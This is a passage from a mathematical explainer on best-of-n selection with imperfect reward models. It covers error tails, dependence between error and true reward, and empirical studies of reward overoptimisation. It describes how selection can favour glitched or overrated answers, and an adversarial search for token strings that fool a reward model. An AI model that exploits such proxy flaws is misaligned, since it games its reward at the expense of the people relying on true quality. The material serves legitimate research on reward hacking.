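| 1,000 | 1.50 | 3.24 |

With 100 candidates, there is a 37% chance that none has the glitch, and the program picks the truly best one, whose true reward averages 2.51. There is another 37% chance that exactly one has the glitch, and that candidate wins regardless of its quality, so its true reward averages zero. In the remaining cases, two or more have the glitch, and the best of them wins. The average true reward across all cases is 1.09, less than half of the forecast.

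The winner's average true reward peaks at 1.54 at about n = 24 and falls to about 0.82 near n = 230. It then rises again, because nearly every set contains several glitched candidates and the program picks the best of those. With 1,000 candidates, about ten are glitched, so the result is close to that of a perfect best-of-10. For large n, the reward model in effect ranks the glitched candidates perfectly and ignores the other 99%, so it takes more than 1,000 candidates to match the average reached with 24.

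The glitch adds at most 10 points, so a candidate's true reward is always at least its score minus 10. As n increases, the top score grows without limit, so the selected candidate's true reward does too. The same argument applies to any bounded error when true reward has no upper limit, even if the two are not independent. But bounded error guarantees only that true reward rises eventually, which may require an n too large to be practical.

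A steady rise requires a different property. An error density is *log-concave* if its logarithm never curves upward. Normal, Laplace and uniform densities are log-concave, while Student-t densities aren't. The glitch isn't log-concave either, because its probability is all at 0 and 10, with none in between. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is independent and log-concave, average true reward never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of true reward. Adding candidates then never lowers the winner's average true reward.

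If the logarithm of the error's density curves downward, a higher score makes low true rewards less likely relative to high ones. At any given score, a low true reward requires a larger error than a high one, and each additional point of score requires one more point of error in both cases. That extra point reduces the likelihood of the larger error by a bigger factor. The glitch has the opposite effect because an error of 10 is far more likely than an error of 5. A candidate that scores 4 has a true reward of 4, but one that scores 8 almost certainly has the glitch and a true reward of −2.

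Gui and colleagues also prove a converse. For any error density that isn't log-concave, there is a true reward with only two possible values whose average falls as the score rises over some range. The best-of-n curve doesn't always show this dip, because each n averages over a range of scores, which can smooth it out.

For normal true reward and independent error, steadiness and unlimited growth are separate questions:

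| Error | Never falls as n grows | Rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Laplace | Yes | No |
| 1% glitch of +10 | No | Yes |
| Student-t | No | No |

### How to measure the tail

To measure the tail, an analyst has to separate the error from the proxy score. For a task with right and wrong answers, Gui and colleagues recommend using the scores of the wrong answers. Wrong answers all have the same true reward, so any variation among their scores within a prompt is error. For a graded gold reward, the analyst rescales the proxy so that one unit of gold reward adds one unit of score on average, then subtracts the gold reward from it.

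The next step is to plot the logarithm of the share of errors above t against t. If the curve keeps getting steeper, the tail is lighter than exponential. If it becomes a straight line, the tail is exponential with steepness 1/b, which gives the height of the Laplace plateau. If it flattens out, the tail is heavy. A flat stretch followed by a sudden drop suggests a cluster of large errors, like the glitch.

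A useful second check is a *Q–Q plot*, which plots the sorted errors against the corresponding quantiles of a normal or exponential distribution. The points form a straight line if the distribution matches. A third check is the *Hill estimator*, which averages the logarithms of the ratios between the k largest errors and the next largest one. For a tail that falls as x^(−ν), the estimate settles near 1/ν over a wide range of k. If it never settles, there is no evidence of such a tail.

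Pooling errors across prompts can make light tails look heavy. If the errors are normal on every prompt but have a standard deviation of 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, the pooled errors have too many extreme values for a normal distribution. Plotting each prompt separately, or dividing the errors by their prompt's standard deviation before pooling, avoids this problem.

The scale of the score can also mislead. Passing a heavy-tailed score through an increasing function that squeezes it between 0 and 1 gives it a light tail. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward can prevent catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning, but best-of-n still picks the same sample. The tail test is meaningful only on a scale where the error is at least roughly independent of true reward. This is simple to check for right-or-wrong tasks, because on such a scale the scores of correct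 answers have the same distribution as the scores of incorrect ones, shifted upwards.

### What measurements on real reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. They had the language model Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were approximately normal with a longer left tail, the Hill estimator did not stabilize, and the exponential Q–Q plot curved toward a light tail. They also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments). The scores from a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B looked normal. Starling's scores were heavier-tailed than normal, with one outlier, and Kwa and colleagues called the result ambiguous.

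Sampling seldom reaches the most extreme scores, so they also used an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340), so best-of-n would in practice never find it. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and they say a stronger method might find worse ones.

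These measurements are of the score, but the theory concerns the error. If the error is independent of true reward, its upper tail can't be much heavier than the score's. True reward is at or above its median at least half of the time, so a large error produces a large score at least that often. Without independence, a light-tailed score is weaker evidence that the error is light-tailed. The texts also began with random tokens instead of users' prompts, and the analysis pooled them all, so the results are weak evidence about the candidates for one prompt.

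The light tails do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on true reward, but they also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined the other half of the model, the distribution of gold reward within a prompt. They drew 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, chosen without looking at the rewards, and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. All four distributions were skewed to the left, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75 (a normal distribution has 0), and the creative-writing prompt was the most skewed. A left skew means a long tail of bad answers and usually a short tail of good ones. The bad answers inflate σ_V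 without improving the best answers available to selection, so a normal forecast for such prompts will tend to be too high at large n. The paper's plots contain no information about the error.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, made a third measurement, but they use "heavy" in a different sense. They divide each score by its maximum possible value and use the Hill estimator to measure how densely the scores cluster near that maximum. They call a prompt heavy-tailed if many of its candidates score near the maximum and light-tailed if few do. Across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each, the estimates ranged from light to heavy, and their method selects more cautiously on heavy-tailed prompts. They warn that the estimator is unreliable with fewer than 50 samples.

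Their finding that prompts differ is useful because it means that one tail measurement can't represent a whole system. But when many scores are near a ceiling, most answers may be good, the reward model may be unable to distinguish them, or both, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which. Gui and colleagues did no better than chance when they tried to predict failures on real candidates from the spread of the top scores.

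None of these studies measured the tail of the error itself on a real reward model. Gui and colleagues, who proposed the log plot, didn't apply it to the public data they used, because 32 answers per prompt were too few. The available evidence suggests that heavy tails are uncommon in reward models, but it is indirect.

### Why a clean sample is not a guarantee

Even a direct measurement can't certify the tail, because a sample can miss rare errors. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 candidates and finds no glitch. The true glitch rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the chance that a set contains at least one glitched candidate is 3% for n = 10, 26% for n = 100 and 95% for n = 1,000. A clean sample of 1,000 is therefore good evidence that a set of 10 will contain no glitch, but almost no evidence that a set of 1,000 won't.

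Gui and colleagues prove that their bound for a defect among the top-scoring candidates also holds when a share η of candidates, selected independently of quality, gets faulty scores of any kind. Halving the fault rate therefore roughly doubles the range of n over which the curve is sure to look normal. But if the faulty scores have a heavy tail, like Student-t error, true reward eventually returns to its starting average, however small η is. For any sample size, there is a reward model whose best-of-n curve is practically identical to a healthy one up to that size and later loses the entire gain. They conclude that nobody should extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

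A forecaster can extend the range only by testing more candidates or by knowing something about the reward model that a sample of scores can't show. One way to learn this is to search for high-scoring bad answers, as Kwa and colleagues did with Starling. Another is to read the few highest-scoring answers in the sample, which takes minutes. In the glitch example, ten of every 1,000 candidates would score around 10 while the rest scored between about −3 and 3, and anyone who read those ten would notice that they were no better than the others.

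## Checking whether the error depends on true reward

The theorems about independent error assume that bad answers get the same distribution of errors as good ones. Real reward models can break this assumption in two ways. The average error can change with true reward, as when a model overrates weak answers and underrates strong ones. The spread of the error can also change, as when a model scores strong answers consistently and weak ones erratically. A steady change in the average is often harmless, but a change in the spread can make the selected answer's true reward lower than a random pick's, even if the error is normal and averages zero at every level of true reward.

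### When the average error changes with true reward

Suppose true reward and error are jointly normal with variances σ_V² and σ_ε² and covariance c. (The covariance is their correlation times both standard deviations.) Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that at high scores each extra point of score then comes with

(σ_V² + c)/(σ_V² + σ_ε² + 2c)

units of true reward on average. The score and true reward are still jointly normal, so the true gain is still ρσ_V m_n. The covariance only changes ρ, which becomes (σ_V² + c)/(σ_V √(σ_V² + σ_ε² + 2c)).

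The correlation ρ between proxy and true reward turns negative when c is below −σ_V². Each extra unit of true reward then lowers the average error by more than one unit, so better answers get lower proxy scores on average. This can happen only if the error has a larger standard deviation than true reward. With σ_V = 1, σ_ε = 2 and a correlation of −0.8 between error and true reward, ρ is −0.45, and the answer with the highest proxy score out of 16 has an average true reward 0.79 lower than a random answer. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that true reward has the larger variance.

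They also point out that a negative covariance raises the true reward behind a given score, but it usually lowers the true gain from best-of-n at a fixed n. With σ_V = 1 and σ_ε = 0.5, a covariance of −0.2 gives 0.94 units of true reward per point of score, and a covariance of +0.2 gives only 0.73. But the positive covariance spreads the scores of good and bad answers further apart, which raises ρ from 0.87 to 0.93 and makes the true gain larger at the same n.

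If ρ is positive, we can rescale the scores so that one unit of true reward adds one point on average. This removes the covariance between error and true reward without changing the winner, so the covariance alone is not a defect.

### Why a rise followed by a fall needs a bend

Since m_n always grows with n, ρσ_V m_n cannot rise and then fall. When a measured curve does, as Gao and colleagues found, no covariance can explain it, and the relation between score and true reward must be nonlinear.

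Gui and colleagues prove this without assuming any particular distribution. Their argument uses the calibration curve Q(u), the average true reward of candidates at score quantile u. A new candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current best of n. The chance that the current best is below quantile u and the new candidate is above it is u^n(1 − u). Writing A_n for the winner's average true reward, the extra candidate adds

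A_{n+1} − A_n = ∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u)

which is the sum of all the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by the chance of jumping over it. The weights are never negative, so the best-of-n curve can fall only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the 101st candidate depends mainly on the shape of Q around the 99th percentile.

The best-of-n curve also has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a peak and then falls all the way to the top of the proxy distribution, the best-of-n curve rises to a peak at some finite n and then falls.

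A bend can appear when the average error grows faster at the top than elsewhere, for example because a reward model keeps giving longer responses higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. It can also appear when the average error is zero at every level of true reward, if the spread of the errors changes with true reward.

### When the spread changes with true reward

Kwa and colleagues looked for an assumption weaker than independence that would still make strong selection safe. They show by counterexample that it is not enough for the error to average zero and have light tails at every level of true reward. In the counterexample, true reward is standard normal. Candidates with true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored without error.

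This reward model is more accurate than one with a standard deviation of 2 for every candidate, since it makes no error on the best and worst 32%. It still does much worse at large n:

| n | True gain, error everywhere | True gain, error only between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.40 |

A candidate with a score of 4 could be an excellent answer scored without error, or a middling answer with an error of at least 3. The middling answer is about 150 times as likely, because answers with a true reward of 4 are so rare. If errors had the same distribution for good answers, some good answers would also get large positive errors and outscore the middling ones.

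Kwa and colleagues say that average true reward tends to zero at very high scores, but the correct limit is 1. The error has the same spread for all true rewards between −1 and 1, so a candidate with a higher true reward in that range needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Among candidates with a high score s, the density of true reward v on that range is proportional to e^(sv/4 − 5v²/8), which concentrates near v = 1 as s grows. The average true reward rises slowly, from 0.29 at a score of 4 to 0.56 at 10 and 0.77 at 20. Their main point still holds, because the gain can never exceed 1, while the less accurate reward model's gain has no limit.

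Gui and colleagues explain the general pattern. If the error of a candidate with true reward r is normal with standard deviation σ(r), the logarithm of its density at score s contains these terms:

−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s·r/σ(r)²

For large s, the first term dominates, and it depends on r only through the spread, so the highest scores come from the level of true reward with the widest error. When the spread is the same everywhere, the first term is the same for every candidate, and the second term is larger for candidates with higher true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that if true reward has a limited range and the spread varies continuously and is widest at a single value, the winner's average true reward approaches that value as n grows. So Kwa and colleagues' limit of zero would be right if the error were widest at a true reward of zero and narrower on both sides.

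Gui and colleagues repeated their main simulations at the same six correlations, but with normal error whose standard deviation was proportional to e^(r/√3) or e^(−r/√3), where r is the true reward. Because r runs from −√3 to √3, the standard deviation was about 7.4 times as large at one end of the range as at the other.

When the error was widest for the best answers, true reward was highest at n = 512 in all six runs. When it was widest for the worst answers, true reward peaked and then fell in the four runs with correlations from 0.5 to 0.8, with peaks at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32. At a correlation of 0.5, true reward fell by 1.94 standard deviations between the peak and n = 512. No answer can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above average, so the winner at n = 512 must have been worse than a random pick. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the predicted fall lies beyond n = 512.

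An error proportional to the absolute value of true reward is widest at both ends of the range. This did no harm in the simulations with a symmetric range, because the first term is equal at both ends and the second is larger at the good end. If the worst possible answer is further from zero than the best one, selection ends up choosing the worst.

### How to check the spread

For tasks with right and wrong answers, an analyst can compare the standard deviations of correct and incorrect answers' scores within each prompt. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. The reward model then ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 71% of the time.

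| n | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

A score of 3 is two standard deviations above the mean for both groups, so 2.3% of each group scores higher. Incorrect answers outnumber correct ones above that score, and selection starts to do harm once winners regularly score that high. In general, this score is d/(σ₀ − σ₁) standard deviations above each group's mean, where d is the gap between the two means and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations for incorrect and correct answers. The benefit disappears at roughly n = 1/p, where p is the share of a normal distribution above that point. Here 1/p is 44, and the true value of n is about 64.

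The result depends strongly on the difference in spread. If the incorrect answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, the point would be four standard deviations up, and the rule would give an n of about 30,000. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the ratio of the two standard deviations has a standard error of about 10%, so a useful check needs a few thousand labelled answers unless the difference is large. Yano and colleagues found that incorrect answers to mathematics and coding problems often have more widely spread scores, which suggests that the check is worth the labelling effort.

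The rule also assumes that both groups' scores stay normally distributed far into their upper tails. Gui and colleagues show, without assuming normality, that an answer's odds of being correct given its score equal the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' densities at that score. An analyst with enough data can estimate this ratio directly among the highest scores.

When gold rewards are graded, the analyst can sort each prompt's candidates into thirds by gold reward and compare the spread of the scores in each third. Noise in the gold rewards puts some candidates in the wrong third, which makes any difference in spread look smaller than it is.

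### Candidates with unequal noise

The spread of the error can also differ between candidates for reasons unrelated to true reward. For example, a reward model may be less reliable on answers in an unusual format. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, using boxes in place of answers. Each box holds a hidden reward, and the chooser sees an estimate of it with normally distributed noise. The standard deviation of the noise is known and differs from box to box.

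They prove that picking the highest estimate can be arbitrarily bad, even if only about log n of the n candidates have noisy estimates. Suppose 93 of 100 candidates are scored without error and the other seven have enormous noise. One of the seven wins unless all seven errors are negative, which happens 1 time in 128. The winner is therefore almost always a random choice from the seven, and the true gain is about 0.02σ_V. Ignoring the seven and picking the best of the rest would gain 2.48σ_V.

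They prove that subtracting a penalty proportional to each candidate's noise can also fail. A penalty small enough to keep moderately noisy candidates may not exclude the very noisy ones, and a large penalty can exclude good candidates. Their method draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps the least noisy candidates up to that fraction of the total, and picks the one with the highest score. If a reasonable share of the candidates have low noise, this method is guaranteed to obtain a fixed fraction of what a perfect chooser would get. It needs only the order of the noise levels, so a rough indicator of reliability might be enough.

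If noise levels are unrelated to true reward, the error pooled across candidates is still independent of true reward, so selection never does worse than a random pick.

### When heavy tails do no harm

In an *elliptical* distribution, points of equal density form ellipses of the same shape, as they do for jointly normal variables. One example is the *multivariate t distribution*, which results from multiplying a jointly normal proxy and true reward by the same random factor, with a new factor for each candidate. This factor is occasionally very large, which gives both rewards heavy tails.

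The average true reward is still a straight line in the score. For any given factor, the pairs are normal and the line has slope ρσ_V/σ_S. The slope doesn't depend on the factor, so averaging over all factors leaves the line unchanged. *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) states that the conditional mean in an elliptical distribution has the same form as in the normal case. *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution* (2016) uses the random-factor construction to prove that true reward at a given score also follows a t distribution. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) derives the corresponding result for the whole elliptical family. Unlike in the normal case, the scatter around the line grows as the score moves away from the mean.

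With ρ = 0.707 and a t distribution with ν = 3, the true gain is about 2.6σ_V for 100 candidates and 5.7σ_V for 1,000, compared with 1.8σ_V and 2.3σ_V under the normal model. The error has the same ν = 3 tail that eliminates the gain when the error is independent and true reward is normal. But here a candidate with a very large error also tends to have a true reward far from average, and true reward makes up the same proportion of a high score at every level.

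The elliptical case requires true reward to have a tail as heavy as the error's. Real answers probably don't meet this condition, because they usually have a long tail of failures and a short tail of successes. But the error's tail can also differ between correct and incorrect answers. Gui and colleagues' result about density ratios implies that if only one of these groups has heavy-tailed errors, nearly all of the highest scores belong to that group. Incorrect answers can therefore get nearly all of the highest scores even when correct answers score higher on average.

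Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful example with graded true reward, which follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. Candidates with lower true reward tend to have larger errors, and the error across all candidates has a heavy, Pareto-shaped tail. As the score rises, average true reward falls toward 0. They find that it falls faster with score when the error's tail is lighter. This difference disappears for best-of-n because the top score grows more slowly with n when the tail is lighter. At large n, the winner's average true reward is about 2/n, however heavy the tail.

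### What correlation alone guarantees

Since so many kinds of dependence are possible, it is useful to know what a measured correlation guarantees under all of them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on true gain for any change to a model's behaviour. Applied to single answers, it says

(true gain)/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) × [(proxy gain)/σ_S − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the new output distribution and the original one. If w is the factor by which the change multiplies an output's probability, χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over the original outputs. For best-of-n, w is n u^(n−1), and

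χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

The chi-squared divergence is 7.3 for n = 16 and 49.3 for n = 100. It grows roughly as n/2, while the KL divergence grows only as ln n, because squaring w gives much more weight to outputs that selection makes many times more likely.

For best-of-n, splitting true reward V into two parts gives a slightly stronger bound. Suppose the scores S are converted to a standard normal distribution, which doesn't change the winner, and V has mean 0 and σ_V = 1. Then V = ρS + Z, where Z has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with S but may depend on it in any other way.

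1. The winner's average V is ρm_n plus the winner's average Z.
2. The winner's average Z is the average of wZ over all candidates. Since Z averages zero and is uncorrelated with S, subtracting 1 + m_n S from w doesn't change this average.
3. The factor w has variance χ², and its covariance with S is m_n, so w − 1 − m_n S has variance χ² − m_n².
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two quantities with mean zero is at most the product of their standard deviations in size.

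The result is

true gain ≥ ρ m_n − √((1 − ρ²)(χ² − m_n²))

| n | Forecast, ρ = 0.9 | Guarantee, ρ = 0.9 | Forecast, ρ = 0.707 | Guarantee, ρ = 0.707 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.59 | 0.70 | 1.25 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 2.26 | −0.60 | 1.77 | −2.86 |

With a correlation of 0.9, best-of-8 gains at least 0.80σ_V however the error depends on true reward. With 100 candidates and the same correlation, the winner can be 0.60σ_V worse than a random pick. For any correlation below 1, the lower bound on the gain becomes negative once n is large enough, because χ² grows much faster than m_n².

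The correlation and n alone can't give a better bound, because for each n some true-reward curve reaches it exactly. That curve rises with the score over most of the range, then drops steeply at the top. On the curve for n = 100 and ρ = 0.9, a candidate two standard deviations above average on score has a true reward of about 1.5, and one three standard deviations above has about −2.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues use their bound to argue for a training penalty based on χ² instead of KL divergence. In one experiment they trained a language model against a small reward model and measured the result with a larger one. The original model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised the score to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the penalties is small compared with the variation between training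 runs under KL. They also prove that in some cases true reward could improve even though their bound can't be raised above zero, so a negative bound doesn't mean that selection will do harm.

### The objection that error is never independent

Readers of the 2023 essay that preceded Kwa and colleagues' paper objected that the error is unlikely to be independent of true reward. They argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in ordinary conditions stops working in others. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more smiling pictures than people. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but will give a high rating to one written to manipulate them, for reasons unrelated to random noise. One reader concluded that the advice to look for light-tailed errors was nearly empty, because any real case would also need an argument about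 dependence.

The writers replied that they had assumed independence on purpose. Earlier work had already shown that optimising a proxy can damage a goal that competes with it, and they wanted to show that selection can fail even when error and goal are unrelated. They agreed that independence was a strong assumption, but expected similar results to hold under weaker ones. But their paper says that independence "seems to be violated in practice" and that the obvious ways to weaken it produce false statements. It suggests looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, so that answers with large errors are not also bad ones.

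For best-of-n, the objection is weaker when n is small. Every candidate comes from the same model, under the conditions in which the analyst measured ρ, and selection makes any answer at most n times as likely. A manipulative answer can be selected only if the model already writes such answers often enough for one to appear among the n. At ρ = 0.9, the worst possible dependence still leaves 62% of the forecast gain when n = 8, but could turn the gain into a loss when n = 100.

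## Comparing the forecast with measured best-of-n curves

The formula ρσ_V m_n gives a forecast of the gain for every n, and comparing these forecasts with the measured gains from selection tests the formula. The test requires a pool of candidates for each of a few hundred prompts, with a proxy score and a gold reward for every candidate. The test is more reliable on prompts that were not used to estimate ρ and σ_V. If the same pool supplies both the forecast and the measured curve, sampling error shifts both in the same direction and makes the agreement look better than it is.

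### Reusing one pool for every n

Nakano and colleagues draw one pool of N answers, then average the gold reward of the answer with the highest proxy reward over every possible subset of size n. The same pool therefore gives estimates for every n up to N. A simpler way to measure best-of-16 is to repeatedly draw 16 answers and record the winner's gold reward, but this uses each set of answers for only one measurement, at n = 16.

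Nobody has to list the subsets. After sorting the pool by proxy score, the answer at rank i (counting from the lowest score) wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(i − 1, n − 1) such subsets out of C(N, n). The estimate of true reward at n is therefore the sum, over all ranks i, of

C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) × (gold reward of the answer at rank i)

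The five marked answers from the start make a small pool. The table shows the weight of each answer for each n.

| Rank by score | Answer | Marks | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 55 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 45 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C | 60 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | E | 75 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | D | 65 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
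| Estimate | | | 60 | 65 | 67.5 | 67 | 65 |

For n = 3 there are ten subsets. D wins the six that contain it, E wins the three that contain E but not D, and C wins the remaining one. The estimate is 0.1 × 60 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.6 × 65 = 67.5 marks. The curve peaks at n = 3 because E, the best answer, has the second-highest score, and larger subsets more often include D.

The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N, but it becomes less precise as n approaches N, and at n = N it depends on a single answer. In general, the weighted average reduces the noise from individual answers about as much as an equally weighted average of 2N/n − 1 answers would, which is 19 answers when n is a tenth of the pool and three when n is half of it. A pool of 256 answers therefore gives a usable estimate on each prompt for n up to about 25. For larger n, the analyst needs many prompts.

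Computing a measured best-of-n curve requires a rule for tied scores. In the public data that Gui and colleagues analysed, about 73% of prompts contained at least one tie for a typical reward model. They give every answer in a tied group the group's average gold reward, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

Noise also tends to exaggerate the peak of a measured curve and the fall after it, because the peak is chosen as the highest of the noisy points. Gui and colleagues therefore widen their confidence intervals to account for the search over n, and count a fall only if the widened interval excludes zero.

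The gold measure can also be inaccurate. Nakano and colleagues scored the winners with a second reward model, trained on separate data so that it wouldn't repeat all of the first model's mistakes. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected its scores to be too high at larger n, because best-of-n would eventually select answers that both models overrate.

### From the calibration curve to the best-of-n curve

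As the pool grows, an answer's rank turns into its quantile u, and the weights turn into the density of the winner's quantile, n u^(n−1). The winner's average true reward is then

A_n = ∫ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1 and Q the calibration curve. Selection uses nothing except the scores, so a winner at quantile u has the same average true reward as any other candidate there. The identity needs independent draws and scores without ties, but it doesn't need a normal distribution.

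The normal model is one particular calibration curve. A candidate at quantile u scores Φ⁻¹(u) standard deviations above the mean, so, measuring true reward from its mean,

Q(u) = ρσ_V Φ⁻¹(u)

Substituting u = Φ(z) into the integral gives ρσ_V ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz. This is ρσ_V times the integral for the expected maximum, so A_n = ρσ_V m_n.

A plot of average gold reward against Φ⁻¹(u) is often more useful than the best-of-n curve itself. Each point is the gold reward at one rank, averaged over all prompts. Under the normal model, the points form a straight line with slope ρσ_V. If they bend away from that line at the 99th percentile, the best-of-n curve will start to depart from the forecast at roughly n = 100.

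The normal model also predicts the ratio of the gains at two values of n, and this ratio doesn't depend on ρ or σ_V because both cancel. For every reward model, the gain at n = 64 should be 1.65 times the gain at n = 8, and the gain at n = 128 should be 1.47 times the gain at n = 16. In the earlier example with Laplace error, the gains were 1.18 and 1.39, a ratio of only 1.18. A ratio clearly below the predicted value means that the calibration curve bends downward, even if the analyst has measured the correlation badly.

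### How many turns a best-of-n curve can have

A best-of-n curve changes direction no more often than Q does. Going from n to n + 1 candidates changes the curve by the total of Q's rises and falls, each weighted by u^n(1 − u), where u is the quantile at which it occurs. Suppose Q rises up to quantile u* and falls after it. Dividing all the weights by u*^n leaves the sign of the total unchanged and replaces u^n with (u/u*)^n. As n grows, this factor shrinks for the rises, which lie below u*, and grows for the falls, which lie above it. So once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one can help, and the best-of-n curve has at most one peak.

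For curves with more turns, Gui and colleagues adapt Descartes' rule of signs, under which a polynomial has no more positive roots than sign changes among its coefficients. Selection can remove a turn but can't create one. In the pool of five answers, the marks in order of score are 55, 45, 60, 75 and 65. They fall, rise and fall again, so they turn twice, but the best-of-n curve turns only once.

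The rule also holds exactly for a finite pool, so every turn in a measured curve, including one caused by noise, has a matching turn in the gold rewards sorted by score. For a set of prompts, the rule applies to the average of their calibration curves. That average can have several turns even if each prompt's curve has only one, for example when Q peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones.

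Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that a best-of-n curve turns at most once, so it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily. Yano and colleagues find the same four shapes for right-or-wrong tasks. In their analysis, the curve's initial direction depends on whether a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half of the time, and its direction at very large n depends on whether the scores of correct or incorrect answers have the heavier upper tail.

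Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. In the earlier example of a scoring glitch, true reward rises, falls and rises again. Limiting true reward to ten standard deviations on either side and adding a constant to make it non-negative would not change that shape. The theorem of Gui and colleagues adds the missing condition that Q itself has at most one turn.

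When a curve does have a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues locate it by setting the derivative of the integral with respect to n to zero:

∫ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

The first test of the method used a proxy with a deliberate fault. For one prompt with 60,000 responses, the proxy equalled true reward except among the top scorers, where the relationship was reversed. True reward therefore rose and then fell as n increased. The second test used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and 12,600 scored responses to each of 800 prompts. Some of these curves also peaked, although no fault had been deliberately added to the reward models.

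### The first large test

Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changes over a far wider range of n than most users would try. Their gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They used 90% of the pairs to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the candidates.

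For best-of-n, they found that the gain in gold reward fits

gold gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. It extrapolated well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest gold score, but that is the position of the peak. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or an n of about 150. Under the formula, gold reward returns to its starting value when d doubles to 4. The KL divergence is then four times as large, at 16 nats, and n is about 24 million.

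### Why α fits the normal model and β does not

Since m_n is about 1.3d, the normal model predicts an α of about 1.3ρσ_V. It also predicts a β close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative, because m_n/d rises a little with n. But β is positive for every proxy whose gold reward peaks and then falls, and no choice of ρ and σ_V can reproduce this.

The identity for A_n implies that a positive β lowers the calibration curve. Among winners, ln(1/(1 − u)) averages about ln n + 0.58, so it grows with n at nearly the same rate as the KL divergence. Subtracting βd² from the gain is therefore roughly the same as subtracting β ln(1/(1 − u)) from Q(u). Each time a candidate's score becomes 2.7 times rarer, its average true reward drops a further β below the normal model's line. The line rises only with the square root of ln(1/(1 − u)), so the penalty eventually grows faster than the line.

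Gao and colleagues link α to regressional Goodhart and attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because selection reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. As evidence, they note that β decreased smoothly as the proxies got larger, which they interpret as a gain in robustness.

That reading is plausible but not the only one. The training answers came from the same kind of source as the candidates, so answers like the winners did appear in training, but rarely. At n = 1,000, most winners come from roughly the top 0.1% of scores, and 90,000 training pairs contain about 180 answers from that group. A proxy could be unreliable there because it saw so few examples. But normal error that is widest among bad answers would also bend Q downward, without any change in the kind of answer. The best-of-n curves don't distinguish between these explanations.

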